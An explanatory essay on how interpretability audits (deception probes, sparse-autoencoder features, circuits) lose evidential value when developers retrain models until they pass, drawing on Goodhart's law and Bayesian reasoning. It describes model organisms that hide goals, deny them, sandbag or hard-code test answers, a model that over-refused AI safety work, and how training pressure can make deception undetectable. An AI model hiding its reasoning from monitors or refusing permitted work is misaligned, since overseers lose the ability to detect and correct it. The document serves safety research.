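# Goodhart's law and interpretability audits: how evidence from inside a model weakens when the model is retrained until it passes

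## What interpretability audits measure and how optimised measures fail

An interpretability audit examines the numbers that an AI model computes on the way to its reply, to find out whether the model has an unwanted property, such as a habit of deceiving its users or a goal that its developer never intended. Ordinary testing examines only the reply. Goodhart's law, an older idea from economics, holds in its popular form that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The law is relevant to audits because developers can respond to a failed audit by changing how they train the model and auditing it again, as often as they like, until it passes.

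Suppose a developer trains a language model, and its auditors run a deception probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. When they ask the model about its goals, the probe's score crosses the alarm threshold. The developer holds the model back and changes the training recipe (the data, objectives and settings), perhaps by dropping one dataset and adding examples of honest answers. It then trains a new model. This time the probe and every other signal in the audit stay below their alarm thresholds, so the new model passes.

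The new recipe may have passed because it removed the tendency to deceive (a genuine repair), or because it left the tendency in place and changed only what the probe picks up (a cosmetic repair). The auditors see the same low score in both cases, so they have to judge how likely each one is. To do that, they need to know what the signals measure and how often they are wrong.

### Probes

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from many institutions, that individual artificial neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Many concepts seem to correspond instead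 to directions, which are particular mixtures of many numbers. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example with a three-neuron model. Researchers record the activations while the model processes text about cats, average them to get something like [0.8, 0, 0.35], and treat the line from zero to that point as the cat direction.

A linear probe does the same job with labelled examples. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a logistic regression on the activations at one layer and one token. The researcher collects text with and without the property, records the activations for both, and fits the weights that best separate them. The auditor then observes a score for each new answer and infers from a high score that the model is, for example, stating something it takes to be false. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic ran a probe on Claude Mythos Preview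 to see whether the model recognised when it was being tested, and found signs of recognition between 8 and 17 per cent of the time.

A probe's success is weaker evidence than it looks. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations, so a probe can work well on activations that have no causal link to the model's output. Activations also have so many dimensions that a probe can easily fit an incidental pattern in its training examples. Researchers therefore validate probes on labelled examples that differ from those used to fit them.

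Reliable labels for deception are hard to get. *Misalignment classifiers* points out that deception is a relation between a text and the agent that produced it, so the same wrong answer can be a lie from one agent and a mistake from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid this problem by training on falsehoods that the transcript exposes, such as an assistant contradicting an earlier tool result. Their dataset holds 163,016 transcripts, and they estimate that less than 1 per cent of the labels are wrong. But auditors mostly care about lies that the transcript does not expose. To test for those, researchers build models with planted flaws, often called model organisms, so that they know the right answer.

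Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 such models at the UK's AI Security Institute, each of which reasons privately about a hidden behaviour and denies it when asked. The probes had worked well on models that were merely instructed to lie, but they did much worse on these. They were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, where guessing scores 0.50. The median fell from 0.81 to 0.65 for the better probe and from 0.85 to 0.52 for an older design. Cooney and colleagues conclude that probes may still be useful alongside other auditing tools (their "weak hope") but cannot support confident claims about what a model believes (their "strong hope").

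Four months later Hollinsworth and colleagues published results for larger probes trained on more data. They tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney's group, and scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random lie above a random honest answer. The probes scored between 90.4 and 99.7 per cent on five of the models, 81 and 83 per cent on two with a secret about the user's gender, and 63 per cent on one that deliberately underperforms at maths. Both of Cooney's probes had a median AUROC of 75 per cent, so the newer ones seem much better, although the test sets were not identical. However, when the models were asked whether they had told the truth, the probabilities they gave to "yes" and "no" separated lies from honest answers about as well as the probe did (a median of 91.3 per cent against 90.8). Reading the activations therefore added little to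 reading the output probabilities on these models.

Both groups fitted a separate probe to each model. A developer who retrains a model has to either fit a new probe or assume that the direction has not moved.

A deception probe also covers only some kinds of deception. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found about 20 linear directions that encode deception in a small model and nearly 100 in larger ones. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared a single all-purpose probe with probes matched to each type of deception. The all-purpose probe improved on the baseline by 0.032 (on a scale where 1 is perfect), while choosing the best probe for each type after seeing the results would have improved on it by 0.108. A low score is therefore good evidence against the kinds of lie in the probe's training examples, but weaker evidence against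 other kinds.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

Unlike a probe, which can find only what somebody thought to look for, a sparse autoencoder starts without a list of concepts. It is a small network trained to reconstruct the model's activations after passing them through a very wide middle layer, where only a few units may be active at once. Each unit in that layer represents one direction, or feature, and how strongly the unit responds is the feature activation. A person or another AI system later labels a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and writing a description.

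The auditor observes that a feature with a certain description is active on certain prompts, and infers that the model is representing that concept and may be acting on it. But descriptions can mislead. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which annotators gave very different meanings to the same direction, depending on which dataset the example passages came from. A better check is to use the description to predict where the feature will be active on new text, or to strengthen or remove the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

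Features also leave a lot out. The same review reports an experiment that replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder of 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. An auditor who reads only features can't see what the reconstruction missed, so a clean result doesn't rule out problems there.

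Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of features as an auditing tool in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and further training not to confess it, and had an AI agent try to identify the behaviour. Features clearly helped in one case, where the model had been trained to be sceptical about AI regulation. The agent identified this in 1 out of 16 runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 8 out of 16 when it could also see active features related to AI governance and criticism of government. But two prompting tools that need no access to the model's internals achieved 15 out of 16, and features helped little across the whole benchmark. In another model, the features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions. This was very close to the planted flaw, hard-coding the answers to tests, but the agent still failed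 to identify it.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same behaviours by different training methods and found that the usefulness of tools that examine a model's internals varied with the method. On models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions and had the milder training against confession, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the tougher training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. This bears directly on retraining, because it shows that a change in training method can alter how visible a flaw is without removing it.

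### Circuits

A circuit finding is a claim that particular components of a model, connected in a particular way, produce a behaviour. Researchers find circuits by treating the model as a graph of components and intervening on them. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, they run the model on "the capital of Italy is", copy one component's activation, and insert it while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that component carries the information about which country the phrase names. Researchers can also delete a component's contribution, which is called ablation.

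If intervening on a component changes the model's output, the auditor infers that the component contributes to that output. This is stronger evidence than a correlation. Researchers usually validate a circuit by asking how closely it reproduces the whole model's behaviour (faithfulness), whether it contains parts it does not need (minimality) and whether important parts lie outside it (completeness). Current circuits often do poorly on these tests. Some match the model's average behaviour on a task but fit individual examples badly, and faithfulness scores can depend on exactly how the researcher does the ablation. Sharkey and colleagues also describe backup components, which make it harder to tell which parts matter. An auditor who checks a retrained model only for the circuit found in its predecessor could see that the circuit is gone and miss another one that does the same job.

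### What a pass is worth

Each of these signals makes mistakes, and Bayes' rule gives the way to allow for them. Call a model aligned if it is free of the unwanted property and misaligned if it has it. The base rate is the share of models from a given recipe, or set of recipes, that are aligned before any audit. The likelihood ratio is the chance that an aligned model passes the audit divided by the chance that a misaligned one does. In odds form the rule reads:

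odds of aligned to misaligned after a pass = odds before the audit × likelihood ratio

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives an example in which only 10 per cent of the available training ideas produce an aligned model. The test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and fails 90 per cent of misaligned ones. Multiplying the prior odds of 10:90 by the likelihood ratio of 90:10 gives 900:900, so a model that passes has an even chance of being aligned. That is much better than one in ten, but far from an assurance. With a base rate of 1 per cent and a likelihood ratio of 2, a pass raises the probability to only about 2 per cent. These calculations hold when the developer discards a failed model and draws another without using the audit result to guide the choice. They may not hold once the audit influences training.

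The likelihood ratio of a pass depends heavily on how many misaligned models pass. *Calibrating alignment evals* illustrates this with sensitivity, the share of bad cases that a test catches. A 97 per cent pass rate has a very different meaning if the sensitivity is 60 per cent than if it is 99 per cent. If aligned models always pass, the likelihood ratio is 2.5 at 60 per cent sensitivity and 100 at 99 per cent.

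Published results on probes give some idea of realistic likelihood ratios. Any detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 has a ratio of 1, so a pass doesn't change the odds. The better probe in *Did you lie?* has a balanced accuracy of 0.65, which gives a ratio of about 1.9 if it errs equally often in both directions, and a lower one if most of its errors are missed lies. With a ratio of 1.9, a pass raises the probability from a base rate of 10 per cent to about 17 per cent.

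The ratio can also differ between situations within a single model. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and to deny doing so. At a threshold that gave 2 per cent false alarms, their probe caught 94 per cent of the false denials made to business customers. It was thus about 16 times as likely to pass an honest denial as a false one (98 per cent against 6). When the system prompt described the user as a free-tier customer, the probe flagged only 2 per cent of the denials, and the ratio dropped to 1. If these had been pass rates for whole models, the first ratio would have raised a 10 per cent base rate to about 64 per cent, while the second would have left it at 10. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts with free-tier users may not "believe" it has the goal, so the probe was not necessarily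 malfunctioning. They add that such personas are poorly understood, which is an obstacle to using probes for audits before release.

The base rate is even harder to estimate. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post objected that training ideas probably succeed or fail together, since many may work if alignment turns out to be easy and hardly any if it turns out to be hard. Auditors have no direct way to tell whether alignment is easy or hard, and if it is hard, most models that pass even a good test will be misaligned.

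### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Let M be a model's cleanliness score, which the auditor calculates from the audit signals, with higher values for cleaner results. Let G be what the developer wants, which is how free the model really is of the unwanted property. The auditor cares about G but observes M, and passes the model if M reaches a threshold. The likelihood ratio measures how well a pass separates models with good G from those with bad G, and it comes from a particular collection of models. Goodhart's law describes how the relationship between M and G can weaken when someone optimises for M.

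Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits the later, more familiar wording about measures and targets to Strathern. It also applies the law to AI benchmarks and argues that as developers tune their models to a benchmark, the score increasingly reflects the tuning rather than the underlying ability.

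In 2017 Scott Garrabrant argued that Goodhart's law groups together at least four different mechanisms. He and David Manheim treated them more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They admit that their categories do not match what Goodhart was discussing, since neither his law nor its relatives ever had a formal statement. Basketball can illustrate all four mechanisms, with a player's height as the proxy M and how well he plays as the goal G.

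In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high M means selecting partly for G and partly for the error between them. A coach who signs the tallest applicant will probably get a decent player but not the best one, because height is only part of what makes a player good.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the measure M so far that the relationship observed at ordinary values no longer holds. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all.

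In causal Goodhart, someone raises the measure M in a way that does not affect the goal G, so M rises without improving G. For example, a coach who puts basketball players in thick-soled shoes increases their measured height but does not make them play better.

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own aims knows that others are selecting on the measure M and manipulates M to serve those aims. For example, an applicant who hears that the coach picks players by height can lie about his height.

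*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that very strong selection on a proxy M can keep improving the goal G, stop making any difference to it, or make it worse, depending on how often extreme errors occur compared with extreme values of G.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together. The lying applicant is an example, because he has also changed the measurement without changing his height, and in their account agents produce adversarial effects through the other mechanisms. They had economic regulation, public policy, machine learning and AI alignment in mind, not probes or circuits. To apply their scheme to audits, we can treat the developer as their "regulator" and the models the developer might train as the possible states of the world. In their scheme, selection alone is enough to produce regressional and extremal effects, while causal effects need an intervention.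 A developer who rewrites a training recipe after a failed audit and keeps the first model that passes is both intervening and selecting.

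## Choosing, revising and training: how an audit puts pressure on a model

A developer whose model fails an audit can use the result in three ways, which differ in how much information passes from the audit to the next model.

With resampling, the developer discards a model that fails the audit and trains another from a recipe chosen without regard to the result, so the audit affects only which finished models are kept.

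In guided revision, the developer changes the training recipe based on what the audit showed. How much the developer learns depends on what the auditors disclose. A pass or fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, so even ten failed audits teach the developer little about how to pass the eleventh. A full audit report can contain far more, such as which probe crossed its threshold, on which prompts and at which layer.

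A developer who trains on the signal puts the signal itself into the loss (the number that training reduces) or the reward (the score that reinforcement learning increases). Putting a probe score in the loss gives the training algorithm the most information, because at every step the algorithm calculates how a small change in each of the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) would alter the score. Training can therefore lower the score without anyone understanding why it was high.

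### Resampling compared with a penalty

The earlier example with a base rate of 10 per cent and a likelihood ratio of 9 comes from Matt MacDermott, who used it in 2025 to compare resampling with training on the signal.

Under resampling, the developer picks an idea at random, trains a model, audits it, and repeats this until a model passes. The 50 per cent chance that a passing model is aligned follows mathematically from the set-up. It holds even if the test would be easy to fool, because nothing in the procedure adapts the models to the test. Only 18 per cent of models pass, so the developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that does.

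For training on the signal, MacDermott also assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, meaning that any misaligned model that fails has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. The developer adds a term to the loss that penalises failing the test. Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, can then remove the penalty by changing the weights slightly while leaving the model misaligned. If this happens every time, all models pass, the likelihood ratio falls to 1, and a passing model has only a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, which is the base rate.

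MacDermott acknowledges that the 10 per cent result is a judgement about gradient descent and does not follow from the mathematics. Nobody can be sure how the penalty would change the path of training, but he thinks the most likely outcome is that models that would have been detectably misaligned become undetectably misaligned.

He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give £1 million to a French speaker and test candidates by asking them to translate a sentence. Alice stops strangers in the street without warning, and the first one who can translate the sentence probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the test, which gives candidates a chance to prepare, so the first passer-by gets the translation from ChatGPT.

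MacDermott concludes that developers should use misalignment detectors to check finished models, not as a training signal. His resampling calculation covers only the case where developers draw a new model after each failure, so the 50 per cent figure does not apply to auditing the same model repeatedly until a noisy score falls below the threshold.

### How far the resampling result carries over

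The calculation treats the base rate as known. But if training ideas tend to succeed or fail together, each failed audit should lower the estimate.

The effect can be large. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that 19 per cent of its ideas work and that only 1 per cent do, an average of 10 per cent. If the first model passes, it has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, as before. If five models fail before one passes, the chance is about 38 per cent, and after twenty failures it is about 12 per cent. The chance falls because failures are more common when few ideas work, so a long run of them suggests that few do. The audit's accuracy stays the same throughout. An auditor who sees the passing model, but doesn't know how many failed first, will probably be too confident that it is aligned.

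MacDermott accepts that the assumed numbers may also be too generous. With a base rate of 1 per cent and a likelihood ratio of 2, a pass raises the probability only to about 2 per cent. He suggests that several decent detectors could together be as informative as one very good one. Six detectors with a ratio of 2 each would have a combined ratio of 64, and passing all six would raise the probability to about 39 per cent. But this requires the detectors' errors to be independent, and six probes fitted to the same examples will probably miss many of the same lies.

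Developers also rarely choose recipes at random. MacDermott acknowledges that engineers who build an image classifier use earlier validation scores (results on data kept out of training) to decide what to try next, and that they usually aim for the highest score they can get, whereas a model in his example only has to pass. He still considers this closer to random search than to gradient descent, and points out that overfitting to validation data is much less of a problem in practice. But the comparison may make audits look more reliable than they are, because a validation score is a single number, while an interpretability audit can show the developer which part of the model was flagged.

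### When training on a proxy could help

A reply to MacDermott, also from 2025, rejects the general claim that developers are always better off keeping a test out of training. It rejects the opposite claim as well. The argument starts from Bayes' rule, written so that every term depends on how the developer trained the model:

o(A | T, training) = [P(T | A, training) / P(T | not A, training)] × o(A | training)

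Here A means the model is aligned, T means it passed the test, and o stands for odds. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, and the last term is the base rate as odds. Training on the test will usually lower the likelihood ratio. If it raises those odds by a larger factor than it lowers the ratio, a passing model is more likely to be aligned than under resampling.

With MacDermott's numbers, a model that passes after resampling has even odds of being aligned. If training on the test reduced the ratio to 3, it would do better than resampling only if it also raised the base rate above 25 per cent. If the ratio fell to 1, the base rate would have to exceed 50 per cent. The ratio could also fall below 1, meaning that misaligned models passed more often than aligned ones. The developer would then do better to keep the first model it trained than to select models by the test.

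The reply suggests that the base rate might rise because a model early in training may be too weak to fake its way through a test, and its values may not yet be fixed. Pressure to pass could then shape those values, whereas the same pressure on a finished model would only teach it to pass. The reply also questions the step from "easy to circumvent" to 10 per cent, because the effect of gradient descent depends on the rest of the loss too. If the main training objective gives misaligned models that fail the test a ten-unit advantage in loss, a one-unit penalty for failing will change little.

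These are arguments about what could happen, without measurements of how often it does. They matter most to a developer that can afford only one or two large training runs, because it can't discard five models to find one that passes. If training on the test has brought the likelihood ratio down to 1, a pass gives the auditor no evidence about the particular model. Confidence in that model then has to come from evidence about the base rate, which auditors find hardest to estimate.

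The reply recommends a procedure between the two, in which a developer with a good test runs it on throwaway models to learn which training ideas are bad, and then drops those ideas. This is a coarse form of guided revision, because the test results influence the choice of training recipe but are never part of the loss.

### Sampling or intervening

Garrabrant's original 2017 account of the four variants included a way to tell causal Goodhart from the others. Causal Goodhart disappears when someone samples a case that happens to have a high proxy value instead of intervening to raise the value. His example was choosing between algorithms by their results on some test inputs. The choice does not affect how well an algorithm performs, so it cannot produce a causal Goodhart effect.

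Resampling clearly counts as sampling, because the developer only accepts or rejects finished models and does not change whatever connects the measure M to the goal G. Training on the signal is clearly an intervention, because the training algorithm changes the weights in order to change M.

Guided revision may or may not count as sampling, depending on what the developer does with the audit result. Suppose a developer knows only which recipes passed and makes small random changes to those to produce the next batch. The developer hasn't aimed any change at the signal, so by Garrabrant's criterion this is still sampling. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a process of this kind, evolutionary selection, in which the states selected in one generation determine which states are likely in the next, and they class it as a form of selection pressure.

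However, MacDermott's 50 per cent does not apply to evolutionary selection. His calculation holds only if every model comes from the same list of ideas on which the pass rates were measured, and evolutionary selection keeps changing that list. Random changes that happen to lower a probe's reading survive whether or not they remove the tendency to deceive, and they can accumulate over enough generations.

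Suppose a developer reads that the deception probe fired on questions about the model's goals, suspects one dataset, and drops it from training. Because the developer has intervened, a causal Goodhart effect is possible, though not certain. Dropping the dataset repairs the model if the dataset had taught it to deceive. But if the dataset had only affected how the model represents its answers to such questions, dropping it leaves any deception in place. Most revisions after an interpretability audit are probably informed by its findings in this way, since developers look inside the model largely to find out what went wrong.

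### Rules against training on internals

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, proposes that developers train a model only on its output, and never on the method that produced the output or the technique researchers use to analyse that method. He argues that people need the technique to find out when the model misbehaves, and that training on it teaches the model to defeat it.

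Mowshowitz was responding to OpenAI research on chains of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The researchers found that strong training pressure on this text could hide misbehaviour without ending it. Auditors use both chains of thought and activations as evidence of how a model reached its answer, and his rule covers both. He also quotes an older warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces some thoughts that are more aligned and some that are just harder to detect.

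Mowshowitz says that keeping a signal out of the loss is the easy part, because any use of a monitor's findings that affects this or another language model also applies some pressure, and the pressure adds up. The OpenAI researchers raised the same concern about their own work. If they fix only the faults in the training tasks that their monitor can detect, they may steer the model towards misbehaviour that the monitor misses. They had seen no evidence of this when they wrote.

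At its strictest, the concern would rule out using audit results to guide revision, and a failed audit could then do little except block a release. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* is more permissive. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, doubts that evidence from internals alone would persuade enough people to take expensive action against a model. It sees research on preventing or removing misalignment as one of the main uses of a detector. That research would involve iterating against the detector or even training against it, so Redwood wants detectors that are robust and cheap enough to iterate against. A reader asked in the comments how iterating differs from optimising, and whether any detector could survive either. A handful of revisions uses far less information than a gradient at every step, but there is no obvious point at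 which iterating becomes optimising.

The disagreement is largely about whether such detectors can exist. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had already named the property in 2022, in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. He calls a tool "robust-to-training" if it continues to give correct answers even when developers train directly on its output. Suppose a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, and the developer adds a penalty to the loss whenever the tool detects this. If the tool is robust, the training would make the model stop caring about gold coins, but with an ordinary tool, it might only stop the tool from detecting that the model still does.

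Hubinger said there was essentially no progress towards such tools at the time. He thought the best route was to understand each change gradient descent makes as it happens, because researchers could then see whether the change removed the goal or exploited a flaw in the tool. He also suggested a small experiment on circuits, using an existing metric for recognising "copying heads", components that copy earlier text. Researchers could train a small model until all its heads count as copying heads on this metric, then check whether the model relies only on copying or uses other operations that the metric wrongly counts as copying.

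His warning also applies to guided revision. He argues that if researchers happened to discover deception with tools that explain only parts of a model, and then changed the training process to avoid it, they would have no reason to believe the deception was gone rather than undetectable. His conclusion follows if their only evidence is a clean result from the same tools. It seems too strong if they also know what caused the deception and can show that the new training process removes that cause.

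### Deliberate and accidental pressure at Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for the model Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, gives an unusually detailed account of guided revision. The company does not train directly on its alignment audits or monitors, but it acts on some of their findings, so they influence training indirectly. It warns that frequent revision against an evaluation, using changes with many adjustable details, can lead to the same overfitting as training on the evaluation.

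For subtler problems, Anthropic's researchers look for the root cause before they change how a model is trained. When one model refused too many requests for help with AI safety research, they found that an imbalance between existing training datasets had made it refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. They showed that these features caused the refusals, then corrected the imbalance without training the model on any AI safety research. A revision like this is more likely to fix the underlying problem than one supported only by a better score.

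Anthropic also restricts what information from the audit reaches the training recipe. When an audit reveals a problem, researchers build a simple separate test that recreates it, and they revise the recipe against that test instead of the audit. The data they add to training comes from a third source. Some information still gets through, because the audit finding determines what the test is about.

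These restrictions work only if developers know which signals reach the training process, and Anthropic did not always know. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) stated in the changelog to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card that it had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought. Four months later, Anthropic reported that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes involved operating computers through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

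Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason without showing it or to keep secrets. The company also disclosed that it had deliberately made an exception to its practice by using tools that could read the chain of thought to filter some training transcripts from earlier models. Both cases concern reasoning text, and Anthropic reported no training against monitors that read activations. But a probe score could leak in the same way if a developer stored it where reward code could read it.

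Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier incidents. A separate error affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid training against the chain of thought at all. Redwood notes that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on chains of thought, so the incidents may not be typical of how carefully it handles more central safeguards.

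Redwood thinks reading 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the larger error. That error affected 8 per cent of episodes, so a sample of 100 would have had a more than 99.9 per cent chance of including it. The chance of including the smaller error would have been less than 1 per cent. For errors that rare, Redwood suggests an automated check that alters the chain of thought, leaves the rest of the episode unchanged, and tests whether the reward changes. Developers could run the same check on a probe score or a feature activation.

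Pressure can also reach a model through its predecessors. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some models at the start of this chain had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Auditors who want to know whether a signal is free of training pressure therefore also have to check how earlier models were trained.

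## Selecting on measurement noise (regressional Goodhart)

A developer who uses an audit signal to choose between finished models will tend to pick one whose score is higher than it deserves, even if the signal has never influenced training. Every audit measures a model with some error, and the best score is usually partly due to luck. This is regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the simplest and most fundamental of the four variants, and say that no choice of measure avoids it. It is also the easiest to correct for, because under simple assumptions an auditor can calculate how much the error has inflated the score.

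### How much of a good score is luck

Manheim and Garrabrant describe the effect with the model M = G + noise. Suppose that G varies between candidate models with mean μ and variance σ²_G, and that the noise has mean zero and variance σ²_E. Suppose also that the two are independent and normally distributed. The best prediction of G from M is then a straight line, whose slope is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Because the noise is independent of G, the covariance is simply σ²_G, while the variance of M is σ²_G + σ²_E. This gives:

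expected G for a given M = μ + [σ²_G / (σ²_G + σ²_E)] × (M − μ)

The fraction in brackets is the shrinkage factor. It is close to 1 when the audit is precise and close to 0 when the scores are mostly noise.

If the mean is zero and both variances are 1, the factor is one half and the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 10 models on M averages about 2.18 on M and 1.09 on G. With 100 models, the highest-scoring one averages about 3.55 on M and 1.77 on G.

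Selection still helps. A model picked at random has an expected G of zero, and choosing from 100 models gives a higher expected G than choosing from 10. A developer who could observe G directly would reach an expected 1.54 with 10 models and 2.51 with 100, so selecting on the noisy audit score yields about 71 per cent of the possible gain. But the expected gap between the selected model's score and its G also grows, from 1.09 to 1.77. This is the optimizer's curse: the option that looks best among many noisy estimates is on average worse than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased.

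Many developers would keep the first model that passes instead of comparing a batch. If the threshold lets through the top 10 per cent of models, a passing model has an average M of 2.48 and an average G of 1.24. If the mean and variance are known, these averages are the same whether the first model to pass is the second one tried or the fiftieth.

An auditor who uses pass rates doesn't need to discount further for this noise, because the rates already include the models that noise moved across the threshold. The discount applies when an auditor treats the score itself as a measure of how clean the model is.

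### Sources of noise in each signal

An error that shifts every candidate's score by the same amount changes how many models pass, but not their ranking. Errors that differ from one model to the next can change the ranking, so selection can favor a model because of its error. Recent studies have measured the effects of several choices that could produce such errors.

For probes, the prompts seem to matter most. Natarajan and colleagues fitted 2,000 deception probes to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the factual statements that followed, the layer and the selection of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7 per cent for the layer and 2.5 per cent for the statements. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, it explained 71.0 per cent. The random seed may matter very little. In *MIRAGE*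 (2026), which uses probes to detect when an AI agent is encoding information, the AUROC varied by at most 0.006 across three seeds.

An auditor who uses the same instructions every time removes some of this variation, but the effect of wording also differs between models. Cooney and colleagues fitted probes to a model's answer to a follow-up question, which they worded in three ways. "Did you lie" gave a median balanced accuracy of 0.82, while asking whether the answer was honest gave 0.79, as did asking whether it was truthful. But switching from "did you lie" to the honesty question lowered accuracy on DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.87 to 0.73 and raised it on Qwen 3.5 4B from 0.82 to 0.85. If two retrained models differed in a similar way, one might get a better audit score for reasons unrelated to its honesty.

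The threshold is another source of error. Cooney and colleagues reimplemented a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, which reportedly caught at least 96 per cent of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The published method averages the scores within each calibration example before setting the threshold, but the released code pooled the scores of individual tokens from all the examples. Once Cooney's group corrected this, the catch rate on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent. If the false-alarm rate was 1 per cent both times, an honest answer was about 25 times as likely as a lie to pass before the correction and 3.7 times as likely after it. This was a coding discrepancy, not random noise, but it shows how strongly the likelihood ratio depends on the threshold.

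The optimizer's curse also applies to choosing a probe. Natarajan and colleagues picked each matched probe by its score on the same dataset they used to report its result, so some of its advantage over the all-purpose probe is probably luck. They chose the all-purpose probe on separate examples, which avoids this bias. Their tests on synthetic data still suggest that matched probes can perform about this well when the type of deception is known in advance.

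The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend heavily on its random seed, which sets its initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and compared the resulting dictionaries (the sets of learned features). With dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of features had a close match in the other dictionary. With smaller dictionaries for the much smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42 per cent. Some features that appeared in only one dictionary still had accurate descriptions, so a feature that is easy to interpret may be missing from a dictionary trained with another seed.

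Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another dictionary about 75 per cent of the time on average, though most features reappeared almost always or almost never. Removing the unstable features, those that rarely reappeared, had little effect on how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations, and many of them responded only to surface patterns such as word fragments. The unstable features in different dictionaries also covered much the same region of activation space, so the autoencoders seem to have divided up the same information in different ways. The higher figure may be partly due to the dictionaries having only 16,384 features, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger dictionaries.

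If an auditor trains a new dictionary for each retrained model and looks for a feature related to deception, the reading might be low only because the new dictionary has no such feature. Monitoring the whole region that the related features cover would probably be more reliable. Both studies also found that unstable features tend to be active less often. A feature for a rare behaviour might therefore be especially likely to be missing from a new dictionary, though neither study tested this.

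Circuit findings vary with both the prompts and the method of intervention. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled the example prompts 100 times and searched for the circuit again each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.56 when they resampled the prompts and 0.80 when they paraphrased them. Changes to the analysis could have a much larger effect. In one test on a version of Llama 3.2 1B, a different way of combining scores and replacing activations produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical one was only 0.086. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

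Some of this variation reflects real differences inside the model. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for the same grammatical task when the sentence template changes. The circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups with almost no overlap. Averaging over more prompts from one template would give a more stable circuit for that template, but it would not show which circuits the model uses for other templates. The variation doesn't mean that circuits are arbitrary. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits outperformed 100 random sets of connections of the same size.

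The method of ablation can matter just as much. Researchers can replace a component's activation with zero, with an average, or with its value on another prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), researchers found circuits by substituting activations from another prompt. When they substituted averages instead, the accuracy of two circuits for completing code documentation fell to zero, while a circuit for the same task in another model still scored 0.92.

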